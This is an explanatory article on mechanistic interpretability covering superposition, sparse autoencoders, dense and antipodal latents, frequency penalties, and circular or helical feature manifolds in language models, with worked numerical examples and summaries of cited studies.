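# Why some neural network features are not sparse single directions: manifolds, distributed codes, binding, interference and activation norm

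## Features as sparse directions, and three ways the picture can fail

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and researchers then have to work out what the resulting network does. Many start by picturing the network's internal state as a sum of a few active "features", each with its own fixed direction. Much of the field's toolkit is based on this picture. But language models also represent things that do not fit it, and researchers have proposed at least five explanations for why.

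### Features and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Almost all such models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For every token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the activation vector. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes an output and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The vector has hundreds or thousands of entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, where both the arrow's direction and its length matter.

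A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, indicating, for example, whether the text is a question or is about dogs. A property defined this way exists whether or not any model represents it, and how a given model stores it is an empirical question.

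One could hope that each number in the list stands for one feature. In language models that seems to be rare. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look for directions instead, which can cut across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave an influential formulation of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis. Every feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present:

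x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

Here x is the activation vector, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Nearly all the fᵢ are zero on any given input. For example, the features for tax law and protein folding are zero on a sentence about dogs in the snow.

That one line combines claims that can fail separately. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split it into the claim that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line and the claim that the model's state is a sparse sum of such features. Their "multi-dimensional" version drops the one-dimensional requirement but keeps the sparse sum. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 formulation, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated one-dimensionality with a different property he considers deeper,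 which is that features add when they occur together and scale when they get stronger.

Broad evidence supports the view that features are directions. In early word-embedding models, which assign one vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, can recover sentiment and the state of a game. A network that plays the board game Othello looked like a counterexample until Neel Nanda found another description of its features under which they were directions, as Bricken and colleagues recount. This showed how much the answer depends on which properties one calls features. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues count the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis as refuted. They regard the weak claim that some concepts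 are linear as well supported, and cite work showing that the strong claim, that all concepts are linear, is false for some models. Theorists still model activations as sparse sums of feature directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) does so while acknowledging that some features have a more complicated geometry than single directions.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly represents far more than d properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by using feature directions that overlap slightly. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so allowing a small overlap can greatly increase the number of features the network can represent. The overlap also causes interference, meaning that a readout of one feature picks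 up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

This interference stays tolerable only while few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were dense, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

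### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find them. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, whose entries are the SAE's latents, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. In the basic version:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

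E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constant offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of D are the decoder directions, the SAE's candidates for the vᵢ above. The loss penalizes poor reconstruction and total activity, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the activity penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input. In either version, a latent is an entry in a learned dictionary, and we need to test whether it matches any feature of the model.

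For example, three features in two dimensions could have directions 120 degrees apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the SAE has found these directions exactly, uses them in both its encoder and decoder, and has zero offsets. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The encoder's three readings are 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2, which comes entirely from the penalty because the reconstruction is exact.

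If feature 2 is also active, with strength 1, the vector becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the readings become 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE puts feature 1 at 1.5 instead of 2 and misses feature 2. Its reconstruction is (1.5, 0), the squared error is 0.75, and the loss rises to 0.9.

The vector still holds the information. If no strength is negative and at most two of the three features are ever active, (1.5, 0.87) must have come from strengths 2, 1 and 0, so a nonlinear decoder could recover both active features. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which x is a weighted sum of directions, from linear accessibility, in which each feature can be recovered, up to a small error, from a single weighted sum of the activations. A model can have linear representation without linear accessibility. Linear accessibility requires more dimensions, and their number must grow roughly with the square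 of the number of features active at once, rather than in proportion to it.

SAEs of real models also reconstruct activations imperfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. We can't tell from that result alone what is missing. Olah has suggested in Anthropic's notes that the vast majority of features may be exceptionally rare, too rare for any current dictionary to pick up. If that explains the loss, the sparse picture is fine and the dictionaries are just too small, but structure other than sparse directions would also cause a loss.

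Finding a direction does not show that the model uses it, so researchers test this by changing the activations. Ablation replaces chosen activations with zeros, or with their average over a dataset, to see how the output changes. Steering pushes the activation vector along a chosen direction to see how the output shifts. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Ablation disturbs everything that the chosen activations carry, while patching isolates whatever differs between the two prompts. These terms are used loosely, though, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists papers that count ablation, or something close to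 steering, as patching.

### Dense, multi-dimensional, not fixed

Researchers have used "non-linear" for several different objections to this picture. Engels and colleagues added a footnote to explain that their circular features are linear in one sense (they sit in a flat subspace) and non-linear in another (the subspace has more than one dimension). It is clearer to ask separately how often a feature is active, how many coordinates it needs, and whether its direction always means the same thing.

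A feature is dense if it is active on most inputs. Position in a sentence is one example, since every token has a position and a model constantly needs it, for instance to predict when a full stop is due. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found latents in SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that track a token's distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. (They use a looser definition, calling a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.) A dense feature can still have a single direction, so it breaks only the sparsity assumption. But superposition depends on sparsity, and the SAE's training penalizes every activation.

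A feature is multi-dimensional if one coordinate cannot represent it. The standard example is the day of the week, which Engels and colleagues found laid out in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so the horizontal coordinate alone does not distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Some other line would separate all seven days, but no line preserves the cycle, because it cannot keep the days in order from Monday to Sunday and also place Sunday next to Monday.

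A feature that needs two numbers can sometimes be split into two ordinary features. For example, a place has a latitude and a longitude, and if the two vary independently, we can treat them as separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature "irreducible" only if no rotation of the axes can split it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together.

A feature is not fixed if what its direction represents, or how strongly it affects later layers, depends on the rest of the context. For example, a direction that means "the entity now under discussion" would refer to a casino in one document and a hospital in another. Sun and colleagues report something similar for a pair of latents with nearly opposite directions. The two seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues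 hedge the finding because the pair might encode a general property that nobody has named.

A feature's meaning can also stay the same while the strength at which a layer reads it changes. Many transformers apply RMSNorm before a layer reads the residual stream, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. If the whole vector is twice as large, the same amount of a feature reaches the layer at half strength.

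A feature can have one of these properties without the others. The weekday circle needs two dimensions but is rarely active, because most tokens have nothing to do with days. Token position is always present, and a single coordinate that rises with distance might be enough to represent it, although Engels and colleagues note that the position vectors GPT-2 learned form a helix. The casino latents are dense, but a reusable slot need not be. For example, a direction for "the defendant" could be active only in court transcripts and refer to a different person in each.

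The three failures also differ in how much they would disrupt interpretability work. Olah thinks most of that work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, whereas features that failed to add and scale would mean going "back to the drawing board". Elhage and colleagues consider decomposability the most important property, meaning that one can understand each feature without knowing the values of the others. Density does not affect decomposability, but a slot whose meaning changes with context threatens it, even if the slot adds and scales like any other direction, because a dictionary cannot then assign the direction a single meaning.

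### Five explanations

Curved manifolds would explain why some features need more than one dimension. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point to growing evidence that many concepts lie along low-dimensional curves and surfaces, so that a value is a position on the curve or surface rather than an amount of one direction. In a joint distributed code, many directions are active at once and only their combination gives the value, which would explain features that look dense and need many dimensions. Binding applies when a direction's meaning depends on context. The network records which attribute belongs to which entity, or reuses a general-purpose direction for whatever the current context requires. Another proposal is that the network stores information in the length of the activation vector or in its angle to other vectors. Every token's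 vector has a length, so a signal stored in length is dense, and through RMSNorm it changes how strongly later layers read everything else.

Interference differs from the other cases because it is compatible with the original picture. Even if the underlying features are all sparse, one-dimensional and fixed, overlap between their directions may make a feature's readout respond to inputs where the feature is absent, or vary with which other features are active. The feature then looks dense or context-dependent when it is neither.

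## Dense latents in sparse autoencoders

Most latents in an SAE are inactive on nearly every token because training penalizes activity, but a small group fires on 10% to 50% of tokens. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, this group makes up less than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than 80 latents. Even so, 80 latents that each fire on a fifth of tokens would supply 16 active latents on an average token, which is a large share because many SAEs activate only a few dozen in total.

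Researchers at Anthropic recall that they often assumed dense latents were uninterpretable noise. Alternatively, the model itself may carry signals on most tokens, which the SAE has learned despite the sparsity penalty.

### One signed number, two latents

Suppose a model keeps one number s on every token, for example how much longer or shorter the current sentence is than an average one. The model stores it as sv, where v is a direction of length 1, and s takes values evenly between −3 and 3. A latent cannot be negative, so a latent with decoder direction v covers only the tokens where s is above zero. The dictionary needs a second latent, with direction −v, for the others:

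z₁ = ReLU(s)

z₂ = ReLU(−s)

x̂ = z₁v − z₂v = sv

If s = 2, the two latents' activations are 2 and 0. If s = −1.5, they are 0 and 1.5. Each latent is active on half of all tokens and the two are never active together, even though the signal behind them is always present.

This pair greatly reduces the SAE's loss. Leaving s out would add an average squared error of 3, while the pair's average activity of 1.5 adds a penalty of only 0.15 at λ = 0.1. A single latent could also represent s if the SAE's offset moved to −3v, since its activation would then be s + 3, which is never negative. But it would be active on almost every token with an average strength of 3, which would double the penalty.

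Many newer SAEs penalize the number of active latents instead of their total strength. One example is the JumpReLU SAE, which sets a latent to zero unless its reading exceeds a learned threshold. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) explain why this kind of penalty does not prevent dense latents either. The average number of active latents per token is the sum of all the latents' densities. Two latents that each fire on 50% of tokens add as much to that sum as a hundred latents that each fire on 1%. The penalty depends only on the sum, so training can keep a dense latent if it reduces the reconstruction error enough. The same reasoning applies to TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents on each token.

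### Removing the dense subspace

The example shows that dense latents could come from a dense signal, and Sun and colleagues tested whether they do. They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents, which contains every linear combination of their directions. They then removed each activation vector's component in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained.

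The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, though it should have had them if the training procedure produced them regardless of the data. For comparison, Sun and colleagues deleted the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE, which still had many dense latents. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents also persisted through longer training, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

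This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the activations, but weaker evidence about what it is. Deleting a subspace deletes everything in it, and a subspace where many sparse features overlap might also produce latents that fire often. The comparison matched the number of latents, but probably not the amount of variation removed, because latents that fire often tend to account for more variation. Layer 25 is also a slightly odd choice for the test, since Gemma 2 2B has more dense latents in its last two layers than in the middle of the network.

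A workshop paper that preceded the study, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, compared SAEs that started from different random seeds. Their dense latents spanned much the same subspace, but the individual latents differed from one SAE to the next. There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a model always stores two numbers, a along direction v₁ and b along direction v₂. Then

av₁ + bv₂ = ½(a + b)(v₁ + v₂) + ½(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

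and a dictionary with the directions v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ reconstructs the vector just as well as one with v₁ and v₂. For sparse features the penalty would settle the matter. On a token where only a is present, the correct dictionary needs one active latent and the mixed one needs two. When both numbers are nearly always present, both dictionaries need two, and that advantage is gone. Sun and colleagues list this among their limitations: the latents they found may span the model's true dense features without lining up with them. So a dense latent that makes no sense alone could still belong to a subspace that does.

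### Antipodal pairs

The signed number in the example left a recognizable trace, two latents pointing in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues looked for this trace with an antipodality score. For latent i, it is

Aᵢ = max over all j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the direction the encoder uses to compute latent i, dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For the pair in the example, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but when Sun and colleagues checked, scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

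Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9, and the score tends to rise with density. The pattern holds in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs of Gemma 2 2B and in a TopK SAE of GPT-2. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan had reported the same pairing in a separate workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, before the two groups began collaborating. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two members of a pair never fire together, as we would expect from the worked example.

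Two paired latents that are each active on 45% of tokens are better read as one signal present on 90% of tokens. Counting dense latents can therefore overstate the number of dense signals by up to a factor of two, and the density of either latent alone understates how often the signal is present.

The pairing may be specific to SAEs. In April 2025, Brian Chen and Joshua Batson of Anthropic looked at the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts the outputs of parts of a model's layers, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Chen and Batson had plausible interpretations for six of the ten features, mostly about tokenization and grammar, such as one that fires on content words and others that fire on newlines or commas. But they found no antipodal pairs. The two features closest to opposite in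 meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14.

They do not regard this as a contradiction, because two latents that share a line in an SAE need not correspond to two transformations with opposite effects. They were surprised that such a large dictionary still contained dense features at all, since they might have expected each one to split into sparser features. Their note is informal, and they compare it to a few minutes at a lab meeting, but it shows interpretable dense features in a second model and a different kind of dictionary.

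### What the dense latents track

To find out what the dense signals are, Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort the dense latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They used one SAE with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They chose the tests' cutoffs by judgment and do not claim the tests are perfect.

Sun and colleagues used correlation to identify the latents that track position. They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model and measured, at every token, how far the activation vector extends along the latent's decoder direction. A latent qualified if this measurement had a rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 with the distance from the last period, the last newline or the start of the text. (Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values.) Sentence and paragraph latents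 are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra newlines that the researchers inserted as formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks. Still, 0.4 is a fairly low threshold. Periods and newlines also tend to occur together, which makes sentence latents hard to tell from paragraph latents. The SAE may even have learned mixtures of the two signals, as in the a and b example.

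Alphabet latents appear late in the network. They raise or lower the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix gives its direct effect on every token in the vocabulary. The latent counts as an alphabet latent if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or at least 90 of the 100 it suppresses most, start with the same character. For one latent that fires on 16% of tokens, 99 of the 100 tokens in one of these lists start with T. At layer 25, 114 latents meet the threshold, and 21 of them are dense, which is about a fifth of all the dense latents in that layer.

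The other 93 alphabet latents fall below the 10% line. Some are similar to the dense ones but have narrower targets, such as a latent for tokens beginning with "br", which fires on 0.6% of tokens. The cutoff can therefore separate latents that do much the same thing. Density also depends on the text used to measure it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) computes it separately for each language and looks for latents that pass 10% in only one. A latent that fires on most tokens of Thai text would hardly ever fire on English web pages.

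In the early layers, many dense latents track parts of speech. Sun and colleagues took 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts in which every word has a grammatical tag, and measured how well the tags predict whether a latent fires. They used AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even broad groups such as "noun" or "verb" did not predict firing well enough, so they combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a single class of "meaningful words". This class reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents, above its cutoff of 0.75. The label is less convincing than the alphabet one because Sun and colleagues chose the grouping after narrower ones had failed. But Chen and Batson found a content-word feature in another model, using another type of dictionary, which lends the label some support.

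The last of these classes has no known meaning. The first principal component of a set of activation vectors is the direction along which they vary most, and the second is the direction of most variation perpendicular to the first. An SAE can greatly reduce its error by reconstructing the first few components, whether or not they correspond to any features. Dense latents in general may therefore only be reconstructing the directions with the most variation.

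An SAE can end up with dense latents for reasons like this. Gao and colleagues found that latents become quite dense as the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, two of their measures of quality got worse at 512 active latents. Sparsity stops helping at that point because a dictionary of 1,536 latents could hold 768 perpendicular axes, each as an antipodal pair, and reconstruct any vector perfectly with at most 768 active latents. With fewer active latents, it could still cover the principal components, the axes with the most variation. These latents would be dense and paired, but we could learn nothing from them about which features the model has.

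Most dense latents in Gemma 2 2B do not fit this description. Sun and colleagues counted a latent as aligned with the first principal component if their cosine similarity was above 0.75, and one antipodal pair consistently met this threshold. The other dense latents did not lie mainly within even the first five components. This qualifies the earlier claim by Stolfo and colleagues that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. At layer 12, the aligned latents do not seem to result from one particular setting, because changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents neither removed them nor produced significantly more.

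Two further classes are latents whose meaning appears to depend on the surrounding text and latents that adjust the model's confidence in its prediction. Even with these classes included, Sun and colleagues explain less than half of all dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but they have no test to distinguish such mixtures from truly dense latents.

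The dense subspace also changes with depth. Sun and colleagues took the latents with a density above 20% at each layer and computed the principal angles between the subspaces of every two layers. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The median angle is near 0 degrees when two subspaces largely coincide and near 90 degrees when they have little in common. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from all earlier layers. Subspaces built from 100 random non-dense latents had median angles close to 90 degrees for all pairs of layers.

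We should expect some continuity between layers, since a signal stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it. But each layer has its own separately trained SAE, so if dense latents were accidents of training, those of a dozen SAEs would be unlikely to span nearly the same subspace.

### Penalizing frequent latents

The main argument for treating dense latents as a defect is that they are hard to interpret. Comparisons in 2024 showed that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. These frequent latents tended to be less interpretable than the rest.

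Smith and colleagues tried to train them away. They kept the usual penalty on the number of active latents and added a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. Up to constants, the penalty for a latent with density p is

p(1 + p/p₀)

where p₀ sets the density at which the extra term starts to dominate. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens costs 0.011 instead of 0.010, which hardly matters. A latent that fires on half of all tokens costs 3 instead of 0.5.

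In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated frequent latents and had little effect on how often the others fired. Reconstruction was slightly worse than in ordinary JumpReLU SAEs with the same number of active latents, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

To measure interpretability, Smith and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent from example texts, then use the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on new texts. A latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. They argue for weighting each score by how often the latent fires. Otherwise, an SAE could get an excellent average from thousands of trivial latents, each firing on one specific pair of tokens, while a few incomprehensible latents did all the real reconstruction. With equal weights,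 the scores showed no clear pattern. With frequency weights, the penalized SAEs tended to do better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed best when few latents were active.

But a better score does not show that the penalized dictionary is closer to the model's own features. In the discussion under *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that frequent latents might be axes of a dense subspace or of a common multi-dimensional feature. Such latents would fire often but look meaningless individually, and a penalty that broke them into rarer latents would improve the scores while making the dictionary match the model's features less closely.

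Under this formula, splitting a dense latent greatly reduces the penalty. Suppose the SAE replaces a latent that fires on half of all tokens with ten latents that each fire on 5%. With p₀ = 0.1, each of the ten adds 0.075 to the penalty, so the total falls from 3 to 0.75. The ordinary penalty would be 0.5 either way. A signal for position in the sentence could split in this way by kind of text, with one latent for position in legal prose and another for position in news reports. Each latent would look more specific and easier to describe, but the dictionary would no longer contain the model's single position signal.

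Smith and colleagues had already raised this possibility, writing that the penalty might be "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". In the discussion they called it pretty plausible that something like this was happening. They defended ad hoc training methods in general, arguing that these have often worked well in machine learning when the evaluation measures what one cares about. The reader replied that automated interpretability scores do not reliably measure that. Nobody in the exchange had evidence on whether splitting had occurred.

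The retraining experiment suggests that the objection is right. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the dense latents come from the activations, and a frequency penalty changes only the dictionary. If that holds for other layers and models, an SAE trained with such a penalty has to either divide the dense signals among rarer latents or leave part of them out. Sun and colleagues, one of whom helped design the penalty, take their results as a reason for methods that can represent dense subspaces directly. Some dense latents could still be noise, a possibility Smith and colleagues also considered. The right penalty would then have to target only those, and density alone is not enough to identify them.

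Neither line of work has had much direct follow-up. Google DeepMind's team announced in the same set of notes that it was moving away from basic research on SAEs, and as of October 2026 no published study appears to have repeated the retraining experiment on another model or family of SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from a synthetic test with known features, in which SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only the most frequent features, about 9% of the total. If real models behave similarly, SAEs are most likely to get common features right, which makes it harder to dismiss a latent just because it fires often.

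## Circles, spheres and other curved feature manifolds

A latent can look meaningless because it is only one axis of a feature that needs several. The best-studied features of this kind are curved. If a model represents each value of a quantity as its own point in activation space, with similar values close together, the points form a line, a loop or a surface. Researchers call this shape a feature manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call the name partly convention "and partly hope", because nobody knows whether the shapes in real models meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

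A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. This can be smaller than the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates any point on it, but it needs a two-dimensional subspace. The surface of a sphere has an intrinsic dimension of 2 (latitude and longitude) and needs a three-dimensional subspace. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 however many dimensions it spans.

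A feature's strength adds one more coordinate. The weekday circle is larger when the day is central to a sentence and smaller when it is barely relevant. Engels and colleagues found that their weekday points varied most along this strength direction, so they suggest picturing the whole feature as a cone with circular cross-sections.

### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no change of axes splits it into simpler ones. To make this exact, they take a feature f with several coordinates, rotate and shift it, and divide the resulting coordinates into two groups:

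Rf + c = (a, b)

R is a rotation and c is a constant offset. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c makes it separable or a mixture. It is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is a mixture if b is zero on some share of inputs, where only a varies, and the remaining inputs form a separate distribution that does not overlap with the first. If a model gave each dog breed its own axis, the breed feature would be a mixture, since a token rarely refers to two breeds. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points is always separable, because the coordinates along its main axes are independent.

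Real activations never satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

S(f) = min over rotations of I(a; b)

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²] )

The separability index S uses the mutual information I, which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. S is near zero if some rotation makes a and b almost independent. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band, with ε = 0.1 setting the band's width. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

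Seven weekdays on an exact circle do well on both measures. Knowing one coordinate narrows down the other however we rotate the axes, so S stays above zero. A straight band can contain at most two of the seven points, so M is about 0.29. By contrast, two equally common features that never occur together would lie on two perpendicular axes, and a band along either axis would contain at least half the points, making M at least 0.5.

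With this definition, Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, which the matrix Vᵢ places in its own subspace. Most of the fᵢ are still zero on any given input, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that no unit vector in one has a dot product above some small δ with a unit vector in another. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the activation vector. The number they can guarantee drops steeply as the features' dimension increases, because the exponent contains the square of that dimension, but their upper bound is far higher. If the guaranteed number is close to the true maximum, a model could store many more features by representing each in as few dimensions as possible.

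The definition depends only on how the points are distributed. A cloud of points could be irreducible even if no later layer uses it as a unit, so Engels and colleagues also ran interventions.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

A circle suits questions such as "what day is two days from Monday?" Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and each day advances the angle by 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Adding two days is then a rotation by 102.9 degrees, which takes Monday to (−0.22, 0.97), Wednesday's position. The same rotation takes Saturday to Monday. On a number line with Monday at 1, Saturday would be 6, the sum would be 8, and the model would have to subtract 7 to get back to Monday. Rotation by a fixed angle is a matrix multiplication, which is easy for a network. But the angle in these questions depends on another word in the prompt, so the model would have to combine the two words nonlinearly.

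Engels and colleagues found circles by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions, because an SAE tends to cover a curved feature with several neighbouring latents. For each group, they reconstructed the activations using only that group's latents and examined them along their principal components. They found circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

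Engels and colleagues had picked out the three GPT-2 circles by eye. When they scored all 1,000 groups by multiplying S by 1 − M, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different way of combining the indices put months 105th. The score tends to put the known circles near the top, but few of the other high-scoring groups had an obvious meaning. The researchers don't know why. They may have failed to recognize some features, the grouping may be too crude, most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, or there may not be many of them.

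A set of 49 weekday prompts (seven days with seven durations each) and 144 month prompts tested whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about what random guessing among days or months would give. It has both circles, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic. Mistral and Llama failed at the same sums in plain notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

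Engels and colleagues then edited the circle directly. They took the activations at the day's token, kept the first five principal components and fitted a linear map from them to an ideal circle. To turn Monday into Thursday without copying activations from a prompt about Thursday, they set the circular coordinates to Thursday's ideal position and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. They measured success by how far this shifted the model's logits, the raw scores it gives possible next tokens, from the old answer to the new one.

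In the early layers, this edit worked almost as well as copying the entire activation vector from a prompt with the new day. It usually worked better than copying only the first five principal components, but the two edits treated the rest of the vector differently. The five-component patch left it in place, where it could still encode the old day, while the circular edit replaced it with an average. The edit's effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

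The circle found by the SAE also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, its plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted to the task (more negative is better). Engels and colleagues then applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6. The fitted plane had almost no effect there (0.03), while the SAE's plane still gave −2.32. This suggests that the SAE found something that persists across layers, and that the fitted plane was partly specific to layer 8.

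They also moved the point off the circle, trying radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles. They concluded from Mistral's top answers that the angle encodes the day. In a separate test, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". The early phrases landed closer to Monday and the late ones closer to Wednesday, so positions between the seven points are meaningful too.

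These edits show that later layers read the day from the circle, but the model could then compute the answer without rotating anything. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports this for Llama 3.1 8B. The model has circular representations of the months, but when asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with ordinary base-10 addition and then maps 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for several tasks. The features in this mechanism repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, with no sign of the 12-step period that rotation around the year would require. Llama 3.1 seems to use the month circle as a format for inputs and outputs, though Mistral and the older Llama may work differently.

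### Number helices and a curve for counting characters

The addition mechanism has a geometry of its own. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. They modelled the activation for a number n as a linear function of

n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

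with the cosine and sine repeated for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. One coordinate rises steadily while the others go round in circles, which gives a helix with several circles sharing one axis. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out when Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for repeating patterns in GPT-J's activations. They chose 100 partly because of its strength and partly because we count in tens.

Adding numbers then means adding angles. On the circle with period 10, 27 sits at 252 degrees and 35 at 180 degrees. These add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 62. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 126 degrees, which add up to 223.2 degrees, the position of 62 itself. That circle alone could give the answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the period-10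 circle. In GPT-J, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) carry the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Later layers combine them into a helix for the sum and read off the answer.

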